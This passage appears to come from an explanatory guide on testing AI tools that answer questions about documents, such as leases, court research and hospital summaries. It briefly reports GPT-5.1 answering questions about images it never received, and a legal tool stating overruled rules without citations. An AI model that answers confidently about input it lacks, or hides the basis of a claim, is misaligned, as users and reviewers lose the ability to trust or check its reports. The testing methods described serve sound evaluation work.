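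Accuracy scores can miss this failure completely. The Decoder describes a study in which GPT-5.1 answered questions about images it hadn't received. The model scored higher when the prompt gave no hint that the image was missing than when the prompt told it to guess. Evidently the wording of many questions reveals the answer. A tester can check for the same problem with documents by asking every question once with no document attached. If a model correctly answers a question about the rent in a lease without seeing the lease, that question doesn't test reading.

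Giving a model only part of a document may be worse than giving it none. If the software cuts a lease off at page 100 and the pet rule is on page 140, the model may reply that the lease has no rule about pets. The tenant could act on that answer and lose the deposit.

### What testers can't see or control

Some failures appear only in a finished product, so testing the model alone would not reveal them. Magesh and colleagues noticed that AI-Assisted Research sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that a filter removed citations to bad law but left the sentences they supported. If so, the claims most likely to be false would lose the citations that could warn readers.

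Workplace studies also show how people use the answers. At NYU Langone Health, residents edited a smaller share of AI-written hospital summaries than of physician-written ones, even though senior physicians found more errors in the AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. Light editing was therefore not a sign of accuracy there. In the Epic study, nearly all the clinicians surveyed found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little checking.

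Court records show that hallucinations have caused harm, but not how often. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly, so the rise could come from wider use or closer scrutiny as easily as from worse tools. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described Westlaw and LexisNexis tools citing cases that "do not stand for the principles" claimed. This account matches the 2024 findings, but it can't show how often the problem occurs either.

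Testing real products is more realistic than testing with synthetic documents, but testers lose most of the control that synthetic documents offer. Lexis+ AI's replies changed while Magesh and colleagues were testing it. They could see which documents a tool had retrieved but not which passages reached the model, so they often couldn't tell whether the search or the model had missed a fact. The same product can also give different output for the same input. When clinicians regenerated a summary in the Epic study, the two versions had the same meaning only 37.9% of the time, so a single reply per question is a weak basis for comparing products.

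If a product accepts uploads, a tester can recover some of that control by uploading a lease with planted facts and known gaps, then repeating the questions with a blank file and a file cut off halfway. Asking each question several times on the same day would show how much of the difference between two products is due to chance.
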